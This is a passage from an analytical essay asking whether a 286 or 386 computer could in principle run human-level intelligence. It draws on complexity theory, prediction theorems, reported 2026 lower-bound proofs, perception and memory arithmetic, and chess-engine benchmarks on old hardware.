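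The computer scientist Hector Levesque used a similar count in 2009 to answer John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Levesque instead imagined a man who can't add but uses a book to sum twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every sum would need 10^200 entries, so it couldn't exist. A book that explained column addition would be short, but anyone who followed it would really be adding. Levesque concluded that we can't assume a rule book for Chinese could exist without giving its user some understanding.

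Adding those twenty numbers column by column takes about two hundred small steps, which a fast 386 could finish in less than a thousandth of a second. A few lines of code can replace a table of 10^200 answers because sums follow a pattern, but most tables have no pattern.

Shannon showed in 1949, by counting, how rare such patterns are. At seven bits per character, there are 2^28 possible questions of four typed characters. If each has a yes-or-no answer, there are 2^(2^28) ways to answer them all. A 286's 16 megabytes of memory hold 2^27 bits, which allows only 2^(2^27) possible contents. Without a disk, the chip can produce only a vanishingly small fraction of these sets of answers, no matter how long it runs.

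That proof about memory covers every program, but only for a typical set of answers chosen at random. An adult's answers are far from random, since a brain of limited size produces them. We can't determine by counting how short a program for them could be.

### How long a learner has to be

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in 2006 that a very short program can't learn every pattern. He measured the complexity of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has very low complexity. A predictor sees the digits one at a time and guesses the next one. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it always guesses right.

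Legg's theorem, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of roughly *n* or more. The proof is short. Take any predictor and write a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every digit wrong, so it never learns this sequence. But the new program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it contains the predictor and a few extra instructions. If the extra instructions take *c* bits, then

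complexity of the sequence ≤ complexity of the predictor + *c*

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity greater than *n* − *c*, because otherwise those sequences would include one it cannot learn.

The limit is close to exact, since Legg also showed that a predictor of about *n* bits is enough. It can run all the programs of up to *n* bits and copy the first one that matches every digit so far. Some programs get stuck and never print another digit, so the predictor must store the number that keep going, which takes up most of its *n* bits.

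A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a billion random digits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first billion. The theorem limits only predictors that must learn every sequence up to a certain complexity.

The theorem doesn't give a useful minimum in kilobytes for human-level intelligence. A 100-kilobyte program can't learn some patterns only slightly longer than itself, but people can't learn all of those patterns either. A program of a few hundred bytes can turn a secret number into digits that look random, and no adult could predict the next digits by studying the earlier ones. Adults therefore fail to learn some sequences with a complexity of only a few thousand bits. The theorem also applies only to the program a learner starts with, not to how much it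 stores later.

Legg also found that beyond a certain complexity, no fixed set of axioms can be used to prove that a particular predictor can learn everything it is supposed to. A very powerful learner might therefore exist without anyone being able to prove how powerful it is.

### Short programs that take forever

Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate, had published a definition of an ideal agent in 2000. The agent, called AIXI, considers every program that could be producing what it observes. It trusts short programs more than long ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Roughly,

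value of an action = sum over all programs that fit the past of 2^(−length) × the reward that program predicts

where the length is in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore counts about a thousand times as much. The full definition fits on one line, but no computer can carry it out. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer.

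Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, can run on a computer in principle. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Each program suggests an action and estimates how much reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its reward. It then runs the programs that have such a proof and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter showed that it does at least as well as any of these programs.

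AIXItl takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps for every action. If there were a human-level program of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, AIXItl would need about 10^2408 program runs to choose each action. AIXItl itself would probably take up only a few kilobytes, since its instructions are the same for any *l* and *t*, and those two numbers take little space to write down. It shows that a short starting program can be enough, but its running time makes it useless for estimating hardware.

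A short program can match so many longer ones without contradicting Legg's theorem, because the theorem covers sequences that take any amount of time to compute. A predictor can be very short if it only has to learn sequences that some program of *l* bits prints within *t* steps per digit, because it can try every such program in turn. The sequence that differs from this predictor's every guess takes longer to compute than the guesses themselves, so it exceeds the time limit. If the patterns that matter in ordinary life are quick to compute, the starting program could be tiny, though possibly far too slow to use.

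Programs can also save more working memory than researchers expected. In 2025 Ryan Williams of MIT proved that any computation of *t* steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can run in an amount of memory proportional to

√(*t* × log *t*)

If one FLOP counts as one step, Carlsmith's estimate for one second of a brain's work is 10^15 steps. By this formula, those steps could run in about 28 megabytes of memory, ignoring constant factors, which is not much more than a 286 can address. But the method repeatedly discards and recomputes intermediate results, so simulating that second could take longer than the age of the universe.

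### Three gates for every bit

Complexity theory studies how much computation problems require, so it seems a natural place to look for a minimum for intelligence. Researchers often measure computation by the number of gates in a circuit. A gate takes one or two bits and produces another. An AND gate, for example, produces a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Shannon showed by a counting argument that almost every yes-or-no question about *n* bits requires a circuit whose size grows exponentially with *n*. But researchers have found it extremely hard to prove this about any particular problem.

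Their best method for general circuits, called gate elimination, dates from 1974. They fix some of the inputs at carefully chosen values and simplify the circuit. If each fixed input always makes at least three gates unnecessary, a circuit with *n* inputs must have about 3*n* gates. The record in early 2026 was about 3.1*n*. As *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) explains, nobody could name a problem in NP that needs even 10*n* gates, and one formal version of the method can't get past 5*n*. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.)

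A bound of this size does not rule out a 386. A novel of a million characters is about eight million bits. If understanding it took 3.1 gates per bit, and the chip handled one gate per instruction, a fast 386 would finish in a little over two seconds. A person takes about twelve hours to read a novel that long. Understanding a novel surely takes more than 3.1 gates per bit, but no one had proved a larger minimum for any problem in NP.

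### An assumption that failed

Complexity theorists had few proofs, so they worked from assumptions about which problems are hard. Lance Fortnow defended this practice in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in some of the stronger assumptions, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

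One of those he named fell in October 2026. It was a stronger form of the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true" and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices to try. According to the hypothesis, even the best method needs 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that this is false. Its new method takes about

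2^(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps, apart from constant factors in the exponent. The fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* works. It shrinks very slowly, though. With a million variables it is still about one, so the method has no obvious practical advantage at that size.

The refutation removed the support for many other lower bounds that researchers had derived from the hypothesis, though Fortnow points out that those bounds may still be true. He also notes that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. But any argument that a 386 is too slow if some problem is as hard as experts believe depends on a similar assumption, which could also prove false.

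### The proofs of November 2026

A month later, AI systems produced lower bounds that need no assumptions, including some that experts had thought were decades away. One of these bounds beat the old limit on general circuits, for the problem of checking that no item on a list appears twice, known as element distinctness. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), the proof was part of an OpenAI paper about something else, and the company hadn't drawn attention to it. Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it when they read the paper.

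The number of gates per bit in this problem must keep growing as the list gets longer. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked version for ordinary circuits. For a list of 2*w* items with 2*w* bits each, which is *n* = 4*w*² bits in all, the number of gates must be more than

*n* × (*w*^η − 3) / 4

once *w* is large enough. The proof shows that η is greater than zero but doesn't give its value. If η were 0.1, the formula would give a negative number until *w* passed 59,000, when the list would already take up about 1.7 gigabytes. This is a major advance in theory, but it doesn't provide a figure for any list that a real 386 would have to check.

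The paper's main result is about multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in modern neural networks. The method taught in school takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Volker Strassen found a method that needs fewer in the late 1960s, and researchers spent more than fifty years lowering the exponent. The lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). He had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling the most famous question in complexity theory. Gasarch wrote in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had thought 2.25 might be the best possible, but had never imagined that anyone would prove it.

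By the paper's formula, *n*^(9/4)/2, multiplying two matrices, each a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, takes at least 500 million multiplications. Even at one multiplication per instruction, that would keep a fast 386 busy for about 45 seconds. The paper therefore proves a minimum for an operation that AI companies use constantly. The minimum applies to programs that multiply the matrices exactly by ordinary arithmetic. A language model that writes one reply for one person mostly multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, which takes only *n*² multiplications. Nobody has shown that a mind has to multiply matrices.

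OpenAI also settled how many steps it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a sound or other signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s engineers had used a method that takes about *N* × log *N* steps for *N* measurements. Aaronson reports that about *N* × √log *N* steps are both enough and necessary, for circuits that only add numbers and multiply them by constants. The older method was therefore not the best possible, but the improvement isn't dramatic at ordinary sizes. For a thousand measurements it is about threefold, if we ignore constant factors.

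Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. It concerns the permanent of a grid of numbers. To calculate it, choose one number from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply them together. Then do the same for every other possible choice and add up the results. The determinant, a standard quantity in algebra, is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products, and there are fast ways to calculate it. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof rules out any similarly fast way to calculate the permanent with addition and multiplication alone. The number of operations must grow at least as fast as

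2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c*. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker.

If *c* were 1, a thousand-by-thousand grid would need at least three million operations, only about three per number. Aaronson (2026) estimates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known method takes around 2^1000. Nobody knows where the true minimum lies between those two figures. The proof also doesn't cover ordinary computers, which can access the individual bits of a number and so may have faster methods.

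Experts disagree about how soon stronger bounds will follow. The main goal is a proof that P ≠ NP, which would mean that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly. Fortnow wrote on 24 November that settling the question was still far out of reach for people and machines. The next day Aaronson wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof was not far away.

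### Approximate answers on ordinary problems

We would learn little about the minimum hardware for a mind even from a proof that P ≠ NP. The writer Gwern Branwen explains why in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to critics who think hard problems will keep AI weak. Lower bounds usually concern programs that must find the exact best answer in every possible case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

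OpenAI's results from October 2026, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, weaken this argument a little. Aaronson (2026) explains that for many problems, it is therefore NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP) to improve even slightly on the approximation a standard method gives. So an approximate answer is not always easy to find. But this result also concerns the hardest cases, and someone who plans a delivery round or a school timetable may never meet one.

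Branwen also points out that complexity theory usually leaves out constant factors. It treats a method that takes *n* steps and one that takes ten million times *n* steps as equally good, because both step counts grow in proportion to *n*. This is reasonable for comparing methods on larger and larger problems. But a 2023 gaming card is ten million times as fast as a fast 386, so we can't use a theorem that ignores constant factors to determine which of them is fast enough for a task of a given size.

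Branwen quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. Nobody can find the best route through a million cities in their head, so a program that matches a capable adult doesn't have to either. It could use rough methods that work about as well as ours.

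## What a 286 or a 386 could do in a second

No proof rules out a human-level program for a 386, but we can count what the chip could do in the time a person takes to see something or say a word. The boldest claim to check this way is about the 286, an even weaker chip. In an online chat in late 2021, Richard Ngo, who also works on the risks of AI, asked Yudkowsky how far better programs alone could take existing hardware. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could "probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", perhaps with "less fine motor control, or maybe not, I don't know". He then guessed that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995.

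MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, published these chats unedited, so the remark is a quick reply rather than a worked estimate. Byrnes knew of no written argument for the claim when he published *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*.

An argument against the 286 claim has to rule out every possible program, so it doesn't matter that programmers have failed to write one that works. Their record does count as evidence about the 1995 claim, because that claim is about what people can find.

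Yudkowsky gave Ngo one reason for ignoring estimates based on the brain. We know a lot about how people and AI systems use energy, and the two processes are so different that nobody would estimate one from the other. He expects the same to be true of computation once we understand intelligence better. He has his own ideas about how to build intelligence, but he didn't want to argue from them because he thinks publishing them would harm the world if they were right, so readers have little to check.

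In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell quotes a more specific argument from Yudkowsky. Some tasks need long chains of steps, each depending on the one before, and a brain can do only about a hundred such steps per second. With a billion steps per second, it should therefore be possible to build a mind that needs fewer operations in total. In half a second, a brain can do about fifty steps in a row, while a fast 386 can do more than five million. This is a good reason to think a mind could need less than the brain's total of perhaps 10^15 operations per second, but it doesn't establish whether a mind could need a hundred million times less.

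Cannell replies that programmers soon reach the limits of any hardware. Game developers needed only a few years to learn what each new generation of machines could do, and he thinks no engineer is likely to get Unreal Engine 5, a modern system for drawing game scenes, to run on an Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The Atari would fail because a modern game has to compute the colour of millions of pixels for every frame, but nobody has found a comparable minimum amount of computation for thinking.

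### Catching a ball with a 286

For seeing, we can at least count the dots. In the comments on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, one reader tested the 286 claim on a simple task, catching a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away. The reader assumed a grey picture of 320 by 240 dots, and a program that finds the ball with just nine multiplications and nine additions per dot. On a 286 a multiplication takes 13 ticks of the clock and an addition takes 7, so each dot takes 180 ticks. At 12.5 million ticks per second, one picture takes

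76,800 dots × 180 ticks ÷ 12,500,000 ≈ 1.1 seconds

The program needs three pictures to work out the ball's path. That takes 3.3 seconds, and by then the ball has landed. The reader thought this estimate was very generous to the 286, because finding a ball normally takes far more arithmetic and the chip also has to move the numbers around.

A camera that takes ten pictures a second, each made of 76,800 dots, produces 768,000 dots a second. A 286 that runs 2.7 million instructions per second can spend about three and a half instructions on each dot, whatever the program does with it.

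An engineer who had written vision programs answered that this isn't a good lower bound, because nobody with a slow computer would process every dot. People were already doing machine vision in the 1980s, and the engineer cited a 1985 paper on sorting tomatoes. In the engineer's example of a tennis match, the program first looks at one dot in sixteen to find the player who is serving, then examines only a small rectangle around the arm, the racket and then the ball. The engineer had used this trick to take a program from 8 pictures per second with the processor fully busy to 30 pictures per second with the processor 5% busy, which is 75 times less work per picture.

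The same trick makes the task feasible on a 286. Checking one dot in sixteen leaves 4,800 dots, and the reader's nine multiplications and nine additions on each take 0.07 seconds. Searching a window of 32 by 32 dots in each of the next two pictures adds 0.03 seconds. The chip would have its three positions after about a tenth of a second of arithmetic, early enough to move a hand. The first search could still fail, because with an ordinary camera a tennis ball twelve feet away is only about five dots wide. Checking one dot in sixteen would hit the ball only once or twice, so it could easily be mistaken for a speck.

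Human eyesight works in a similar way. The engineer pointed out that we see sharply only in a patch about one degree wide, and rather badly more than five degrees from the centre. In a well-known experiment, many people counting the passes in a ball game fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through it.

So the dot count rules out only programs that examine all of every picture. By Moravec's figure of 100 instructions for each edge or movement detected, a 286 could check about 2,700 points ten times a second, and a fast 386 about 11,000, enough for a picture of roughly 105 by 105 points. That may be enough to follow a ball across a plain background. Recognising whatever is on a kitchen table is much harder. EfficientNet-B2, the picture-sorting program that Carlsmith used, would take a fast 386 a minute and a half per picture, even at one instruction per FLOP.

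Motor control, the one weakness Yudkowsky mentioned, may be less of a problem than sight. A robot that adjusts each of its thirty joints a hundred times a second makes 3,000 adjustments per second. A 286 running nothing else could execute 900 instructions for each adjustment.

### What fits in sixteen megabytes

Byrnes found the objection about dots plausible, but he also doubted that a 286's 16 megabytes of memory are enough. A person storing two bits per second for twelve hours a day, the rate Minsky used, would fill that memory in a little over four years. Sixteen megabytes is an eighth of Landauer's total for a lifetime and less than a five-hundredth of Byrnes's first limit of ten gigabytes.

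Vocabulary would take up little of a 286's memory. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a post about which computers are too weak to run a dangerous AI, makes a good case that very small memories are not enough. A plain list of 10,000 English words takes up 76 kilobytes, so it wouldn't fit uncompressed in the 64 kilobytes of a Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. A memory of 512 kilobytes has room for about 5,000 words if the program describes each with a hundred one-byte numbers, as language programs often do. But a 286 with all its memory has 16 megabytes, 32 times as much. By Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess, everything an English speaker knows about the language takes up 1.5 megabytes, which would leave more than 14 for everything else.

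The rest is knowledge of the world. The post's example is SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that could hold a conversation in English, but only about a set of toy blocks. It knew fewer than 500 words and needed roughly 450 to 650 kilobytes. A 286 could hold a couple of dozen programs of that size, but an adult can talk about far more subjects than that.

In a later post, *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, the same writer judges that 64 kilobytes of total storage is definitely too little for an AI that could free itself from human control, and that two megabytes is very likely too little. These are rough estimates, and even if both are right, they don't rule out such an AI on a 286 with 16 megabytes.

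A program could save some memory by working out anything that follows from rules instead of storing it. But Landauer counted only what his readers couldn't already guess, so this wouldn't reduce his total by much.

A program could instead store only part of what an adult knows. Much of what people remember, such as old acquaintances and the plots of films, has little to do with their work. If a well-chosen eighth of Landauer's total is enough to do an adult's intellectual work, it would just about fit in 16 megabytes, leaving hardly any room for the program that uses it. If Byrnes's ten gigabytes is closer to the truth, the program would have to omit 99.8% of what an adult knows, and people would very likely notice the gaps.

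### Four million instructions per word

A disk makes the memory problem less severe. Suppose we have a fast 386 with 4 or 16 megabytes of memory and the 40-megabyte disk of Compaq's first model, or a 300-megabyte one, which some buyers could afford by the early 1990s. This is how much of a lifetime's memories would fit:

| Estimate of what an adult remembers | 4 MB memory | 16 MB memory | 40 MB disk | 300 MB disk |
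| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landauer, 125 MB | 3% | 13% | 32% | all |
| Minsky, 400 MB | 1% | 4% | 10% | 75% |
| Byrnes's first limit, 10 GB | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Byrnes's revised limit, 100 GB | 0.004% | 0.016% | 0.04% | 0.3% |

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or one word every 0.4 seconds. In that time a fast 386 runs about 4.4 million instructions, and a fast 286 about 1.1 million. This is plenty for some language tasks. Finding a word in an alphabetical list of 40,000 takes at most 16 comparisons, or perhaps a thousand instructions, because each comparison halves the part of the list still to search.

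Working out what a sentence means takes more care. Suppose the sentence has ten words with five possible meanings each. That makes about ten million combinations, and at a hundred instructions each, the chip would need a minute and a half to try them all. A better program would check the words two at a time to see which meanings go together. That takes 1,125 checks, which the chip can do in about a hundredth of a second.

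Those checks are quick only if the facts they use are already in memory. A good disk of the late 1980s took about 25 milliseconds to find a location and could then read about half a megabyte per second. If each of the 1,125 checks had to go to the disk, the sentence would take 28 seconds. The program has time for about 16 disk look-ups per spoken word, so it has to keep everyday common sense in memory and use the disk for rarer facts.

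The program also has to find the right data on the disk. Reading the whole 40-megabyte disk takes 80 seconds, long enough for someone to say 200 words. An index avoids this, but people can recall the same thing from many cues, and a program that did the same would need an index entry for each cue. Indexing Minsky's ten million items of common sense under ten cues each, at four bytes per entry, would take 400 megabytes, four times as much as the items themselves.

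These are rough times for a fast 386, at one instruction per FLOP where the work is in FLOPs:

| Task | Time | At human speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add twenty ten-digit numbers | under 0.001 seconds | easy |
| Find a word in a list of 40,000 | about 0.0001 seconds | easy |
| Choose the meanings of ten words | 0.01 seconds | possible if it checks pairs, with the facts in memory |
| Follow a ball from one picture to the next | under 0.02 seconds | possible with a small window |
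| Fetch ten facts from the disk | 0.25 seconds | possible with a good index |
| Search all 16 MB of memory | 1.5 seconds | too slow to do for every word |
| Recognise the object in a picture, with EfficientNet-B2 | 90 seconds | far too slow |
| Understand one second of speech, with Drexler's example | 90 seconds | far too slow |
| Read a whole 300 MB disk | 10 minutes | far too slow |

The times for pictures and speech are for particular programs, and better ones could be much faster. Telephone-quality sound has about 8,000 measurements per second, so a fast 386 can run nearly 1,400 instructions for each. That is far more than it can run for each dot of a video, so a 386 with a clever program may be able to handle hearing even if it can't handle good eyesight.

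A modern language model almost certainly couldn't run on a machine this slow. A neural network that used every parameter for every word could have only about a million parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. Any human-level program for a 386 would have to use only a tiny fraction of its knowledge at any given moment. Byrnes's story about the forgotten school drawing suggests that people do this too, but nobody knows whether the fraction they use is anywhere near as small.

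### A thousand times slower

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge mentioned another way to use weak hardware, though he thought it was far-fetched. A machine less powerful than a brain might run a human equivalent if we accepted an artificial being that was "literally slow".

A mind running at a thousandth of human speed on a fast 386 would take nearly seven minutes to say each word, and the machine could execute 4.4 billion instructions in that time. A ten-word sentence would take a little over an hour, and a 400-word letter almost two days. The mind would need eleven months to do what a person does in an eight-hour working day. It couldn't hold a conversation or catch a ball, but it could play chess by post or work on a proof.

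Much of what was too slow before is fast enough for the slow mind. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the slow mind may take 100 seconds over each. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 90 seconds at best, though without a coprocessor it could need fifty times as long. The speech program would have time to spare if someone recorded the speech first. The machine could also read all 125 megabytes of Landauer's lifetime total from its disk for every word, because that takes only about four minutes.

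Even running a thousand times slower than a human mind, the chip could not imitate the brain cell by cell. It would execute about 11 billion instructions for every second of human thought, while the low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range is 10 trillion FLOPs.

Extra time doesn't add storage. If an adult needs ten gigabytes of knowledge, a machine with a 300-megabyte disk is too small however long it runs. Someone would also have to copy that knowledge from another machine, since the slow mind would take twenty thousand years to live through a twenty-year upbringing.

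### The kind of program that is left

A program that ran a mind on a 386 at human speed couldn't search all its stored knowledge for each thought or examine every dot of a sharp moving picture. It could still work mainly with text, keep a few megabytes of common sense in memory, and fetch a dozen or so facts from a disk for each word. These sums don't rule out such a program if an adult's useful knowledge comes to hundreds of megabytes rather than tens of gigabytes. A 286 can run a quarter as many instructions per word, so it would need an even better program.

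Whether people could ever write one is a harder question. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* takes Yudkowsky's 1995 home computer to be something like a 90 MHz Pentium. The writer thinks that even the Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer with eight megabytes of memory that ran at 160 million FLOP/s, is probably too weak for anyone to create a human-level AI on it by accident. People have had Cray-1s for nearly half a century, and desktop computers caught up with them in the late 1990s, yet nobody has created a human-level AI on a machine that weak. This is some evidence that the program isn't easy to find, but it's weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he allowed a hundred years or more and few people have since looked for a human-level program that small.

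The same writer commented under Byrnes's post that it would be very hard to prove that a 1995 home computer couldn't be the seed of a human-level AI. The computer could hold the complete DNA of one of the simplest bacteria, about 1.3 million letters or 330 kilobytes, along with a simple model of the atoms in the bacterium's largest protein. A program might use these to design and then build better hardware. But then the 1995 machine would only have to start the process, and the human-level thinking could happen on later computers.

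## Chess programs and small brains

In 1997 a supercomputer beat the world chess champion. A program released in 2016 could probably have done the same on a mid-1990s home computer, and by one set of measurements a 386 would have been enough. Chess is the best-measured case of a mental skill that turned out to need far less hardware than people first used.

The supercomputer was IBM's Deep Blue, which narrowly beat Garry Kasparov. A chess program tries out moves and replies, gives each position it reaches a score, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, describes a machine with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips that did nothing but chess. Together they examined about 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each one, so the whole machine did the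 work of about

200 million positions × 40,000 instructions = 8 × 10^12 instructions per second

That is roughly 700,000 fast 386s.

### A 2016 program on old home computers

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. Someone rated *d* points below an opponent should expect to score this fraction of the points:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A player rated 100 points below an opponent should score 36%, and one rated 400 points below should score 9%. Kasparov's rating was about 2850, and most grandmasters are above 2500.

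In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how strong a modern chess program would be on old computers. He had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs that don't use a neural network, play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older programs. He slowed it down by limiting how many positions it could examine. Then he used old speed tests to work out which computers could have examined that many in a tournament game.

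Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 on a 2019 PC. On a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997 it would have reached about 3000, and it matched Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486, the 386's successor, ran at about 70 MIPS in 1994, so by this estimate a home computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. A fast 386 would have been about six times too slow, needing some 18 minutes per move instead of the usual three.

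A year later, Hippke (2021) redid the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using chess speeds that people had measured on real PCs, which he thought more reliable than MIPS. He started from a rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 when it examines 17.5 million positions per move. He had the program play against a copy of itself that had half as much time, noted how many rating points the copy lost, and repeated this for twelve halvings. Among the measured speeds was that of a 33 MHz 386, which examines about 1,000 positions per second. The last column below is based on that speed.

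| Positions per move | Rating | Time per move on a fast 386 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | nearly 5 hours |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 18 minutes |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 4.6 minutes |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 2.3 minutes |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 68 seconds |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 17 seconds |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 4 seconds |

Kasparov's rating falls between two rows of the table, at about 83,000 positions per move. A fast 386 would search that many in under 90 seconds. With three minutes per move, it should play at a rating of about 3000, higher than any human has reached.

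Hippke instead moved the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. The later date is hard to reconcile with his own speed figures unless each move gets only a few seconds, because even a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 would need only 13 seconds to examine 83,000 positions. He warns that the speeds he matched to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few, so the number of positions is a better guide than the date.

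The 386's rating is also uncertain because it comes from a slowed-down modern computer with more memory than most 386s had, and because the starting figure of 3302 comes from games between programs, whose ratings may not match people's exactly. But even at a quarter of the measured speed, a real 386 would still play at about 2750, a rating few grandmasters ever reach. The least computing power needed for world-class chess at tournament speed is therefore probably at or near that of a 386. With only four seconds per move, the machine plays like a decent club player.

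### How much came from better programs

Hardware and programs improved together, so separating their effects on the strength of chess computers takes some care. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, distinguishes better programs, bigger computers, and programs better suited to bigger computers. Only the first would help someone with a 386. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that ran an old program on new hardware and a new program on old hardware.

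In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) measured how much of the improvement in computer chess came from faster hardware and how much from better programs. He first tested Rebel 6.0, a program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish, so he couldn't tell how far behind it was. He then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one. Good home processors had become about eight times faster over the same period, and giving the older version that much extra speed closed between 30% and 50% of the gap in playing strength. Better programs therefore account for at least half of the improvement, though he tested only games of thirty seconds or less.

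The range is wide because the gap is 631 points when versions of Stockfish play each other but 379 when they play many different programs. Games between related programs seem to exaggerate differences. If that also happened when Stockfish 8 played slower copies of itself, the slow copies are stronger than the table indicates, which strengthens the case for the 386.

Until the mid-2000s, desktop PCs were fast enough for champion-level chess but lacked the program to play it. According to AI Impacts, the highest computer rating passed the highest human rating in 2006, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902. Rebel 6.0 was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. By the table above, Stockfish 8 would reach that level on a slightly slower Pentium with less than three seconds per move.

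In his first study, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 needed 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the PC programs of the time, but he found that this advantage shrank on machines as slow as a 386. He thinks any program can do only so much on a very slow computer, and he guesses that the factor will stay below 1,000. The reduction in computation compared with Deep Blue is much larger, a factor of about 100,000 based on his figure of 68 MIPS, because Deep Blue relied on examining an enormous number of positions.

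### Chess in four kilobytes

The program itself can also be tiny. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* reports on a contest for chess programs of at most 4,096 bytes, about two pages of text. The top two, ice4 and 4ku, both had ratings above 3000.

More recent lists give similar ratings. CCRL (2026), which rates programs by having them play each other, put 4ku at 3059 in May 2026. CEGT's *rating lists November 02nd 2025* (2025) puts ice4 at 3036. The best version of Stockfish was rated 3792 on the CCRL list, so 4ku would probably score one or two points in a hundred games against it, which is more than almost any human player would score.

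The four-kilobyte limit covers different things in different programs. The small version of *4ku* (kz04px) is compressed program text, which the computer has to unpack and translate into instructions before each run. The translating program is far larger than 4 kilobytes, and 4ku also has an ordinary version without the size limit. *4k.c* (Masaitis) meets a stricter standard, as it is a finished program of at most 4,096 bytes that needs no outside software libraries. All of these programs use more memory once they are running, and their ratings are for modern processors. They show that the knowledge needed for superhuman chess can fit in a four-thousandth of a 286's memory, but not that a 286 could use it fast enough.

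### A brain smaller than an insect's

In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Paul Christiano said that a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain" is enough to play chess much better than a human. People used to think that playing chess well took all of a person's intelligence. He thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, though nobody knows how much better. Reasoning from chess, he found it quite conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would be much better than people at both.

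His claim about insects can be roughly checked. A honeybee has about a million neurons, a hundred-thousandth of the human number. If computation is proportional to neurons, Carlsmith's range for the human brain scales down to 10^8 to 10^12 FLOP/s for a bee. Moravec's figure for an insect, 100 MIPS, is at the bottom of that range. Matching Kasparov takes about 68 MIPS according to Hippke's first study and about 5 according to his second. So champion-level chess seems to need less computation than a bee's brain performs, but "very much smaller" is right only if the bee does much more computing than Moravec thought.

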